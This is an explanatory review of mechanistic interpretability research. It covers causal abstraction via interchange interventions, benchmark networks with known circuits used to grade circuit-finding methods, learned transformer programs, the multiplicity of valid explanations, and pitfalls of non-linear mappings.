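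Suppose a program reads four letters. One variable records whether the first two match, and another records whether the last two match. The program answers "yes" if the two variables have the same value.

| Input | First two match | Last two match | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABC | Yes | No | No |
| DEFF | No | Yes | No |
| AABC, with the first variable taken from DEFF | No | No | Yes |

To test a claim that certain neurons hold the first variable, researchers can make the same change in the network by running it on AABC with those neurons set to the activations they have on DEFF. If the claim is right, the network should output "yes", even though it outputs "no" for each input on its own. The share of such swaps on which the network and the program agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If they agree on every allowed swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

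An existing training method assigns each variable in the program to a part of the network, makes random swaps in both, and penalizes the network when its answer differs from the program's. The method never makes swaps in the parts with no assigned variable, and Gupta and colleagues found that those parts still affected the trained networks' answers. They added a second penalty for when a swap in one of the unassigned parts changes the answer.

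The 16 networks in the main evaluation passed both kinds of swap 100% of the time on validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, of which 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's name circuit. Their weights look much more natural than Tracr's. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr version.

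### Grading the circuit finders

The circuits in these networks are known, so Gupta and colleagues could test how well five automatic circuit-finding methods separated the connections in the circuit from the rest. ACDC was one of the best. It works backward through the network and removes each connection that makes little difference to the output. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't shown which of the two was better. Attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did badly in its basic form, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

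This ranking may not carry over to ordinary models. The gradients in the 16 networks were very small, perhaps because the networks were trained to 100%, which would disadvantage methods that use gradients. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best on the ordinary language models in the MIB benchmark.

The answer key also makes it possible to grade the tests themselves. Gupta and colleagues kept only the true circuit in each network and mean-ablated everything else, much as Wang and colleagues had done with the name circuit. A good test should give a correct circuit a high score, but the results varied enormously:

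| Task | Accuracy with only the true circuit |
|---|---|
| Detect spam from keywords | 100% |
| Count words by their length | 96.7% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 82.9% |
| Copy the input | 63.2% |
| Fraction of "x", to within 0.05 | 0% |

The 0% is partly due to a strict standard. If answers within 0.25 count as correct, the fraction network scores 84.1%, although an error of 0.25 is large for a number between 0 and 1. Even so, someone who didn't already know the right circuit could easily have rejected it.

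Gupta and colleagues suspect that ablating so many parts at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. Their training had also swapped only one unassigned part at a time, so other parts could compensate. To discourage this in 69 networks added later, they swapped a random half of the unassigned parts together.

The answer key may also be slightly wrong. When the researchers zero-ablated the unassigned parts one at a time, some of these supposedly irrelevant parts mattered a great deal. In one network, half of them each changed at least 75% of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. The answer key is therefore well established for the kind of swap used in training, but less so for other changes.

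A method that finds the right circuits here has passed a test on small networks that each do one task and that researchers trained to keep irrelevant parts out of the way. This is evidence for the method, but not for any particular circuit it finds in a language model. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar. GPT-2 Small has no comparably clean division. When Gupta and colleagues swapped single components there, the model got the name wrong 2.8% of the time on average for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for those outside it. Some outside components mattered more than some inside. (These averages leave out the first MLP layer, which the published circuit doesn't cover and whose replacement almost always led to a wrong answer.)

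### Networks that convert into code

Restricting a network so that it can only learn programs gives both a trained network and a known program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, did this by giving each variable its own place in the residual stream. Most heads attend to exactly one position and copy one variable from it, while others count matching positions. Each MLP layer is a lookup table with two inputs. Gradient descent can't easily make all-or-nothing choices, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them into single choices. The finished network converts automatically into Python code that does exactly the same thing.

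Replacing such a network with its code loses no accuracy, but the restrictions make the network harder to train. The programs were tested on seven small tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. They reached more than 99% accuracy on five tasks, 98.4% on a harder counting task, and only 75.7% on listing symbols by how often they appear. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But on labeling names in news articles, the program scored 76.1 on a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary transformer.

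Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive. One program for sorting short lists was about 300 lines long, not counting the weights for the final answer, and relied on various rules of thumb. For instance, one head attends to a 1 when filling the first places in the list and to a 4 when filling later ones. A RASP program written by a person can sort with two layers and a single head.

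In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that the accuracy figures had also overstated the programs' performance, because they counted each token separately. A program for listing symbols by frequency got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

Another of their programs reports how often each symbol in a list appears. It scored 100% on a random test set, but when given seven 4s, it gave a count of six. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but could not output 7, because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols and found 42 mistakes. After they added training examples with higher counts, five retrained models made no mistakes.

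The frequency program was harder to understand. Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes to particular weights, such as one that turned a correct count into support for the wrong symbol. But they couldn't fully work out how the program ranks symbols, even though they had all of its code.

### One network, thousands of explanations

Knowing one program that a network follows doesn't rule out others. Different networks used different methods, the Clock and the Pizza, for the same sums. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations could fit a single network. They chose networks small enough that they could try every possibility.

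Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logical steps:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had at least one such match, so a perfect score couldn't show which algorithm the network used.

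These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the researchers count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so the network's behavior gives little basis for telling explanations apart. In line with this, networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

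Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. The researchers also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

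Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that it doesn't matter if explanations differ, as long as they help people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This argument applies only to the inputs that the researchers tested, since explanations that agree on those inputs may differ on others.

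### When the mapping does the computing

The neurons that encode one variable may also encode others. Researchers therefore often transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, swap some of the transformed numbers, and then reverse the transformation. The function is usually linear, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that can do the task, under fairly mild assumptions.

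The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. A complicated enough function can then, in effect, recover the whole input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. This means the function does computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

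This also happened in practice, even in networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible trained function, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models almost perfectly. It also matched the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

One remedy is to allow only linear functions. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the match under linear functions improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways. If a language model did the same, a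 linear test could miss a correct explanation.

Linear functions can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a hypothesized variable. In one test, functions slightly more flexible than rotations made the subject's gender more likely to appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where each variable is in the network. For that, each variable needs its own block of the network.

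A second remedy is to test the function on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible function with one set of names and tested it with another, the match was poor. The function had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the variable. Such a test can rule out many explanations that fit only because of the function, though it can't prove that an explanation is the only one.

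### Asking only whether two networks match

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They treat two explanations as equivalent, despite any other differences, if every network that fits one also fits the other.

To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's, after allowing for linear transformations. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If each is closer half the time, the score is 1, and the two networks probably work alike.

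They first tried this on networks whose programs they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six RASP programs sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks from the same program got high scores. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The method therefore distinguished programs that give the same answers, and its scores were higher for programs that were more alike.

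Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But models in the same family also share a design and much of their training, which could explain some of the similarity.

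Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had published, assuming that those components don't matter. The causal scrubbing results make that assumption doubtful for GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva knew which networks should match when they used their own programs, but for GPT-2 and Pythia they could check their results only against published circuits that might be wrong.
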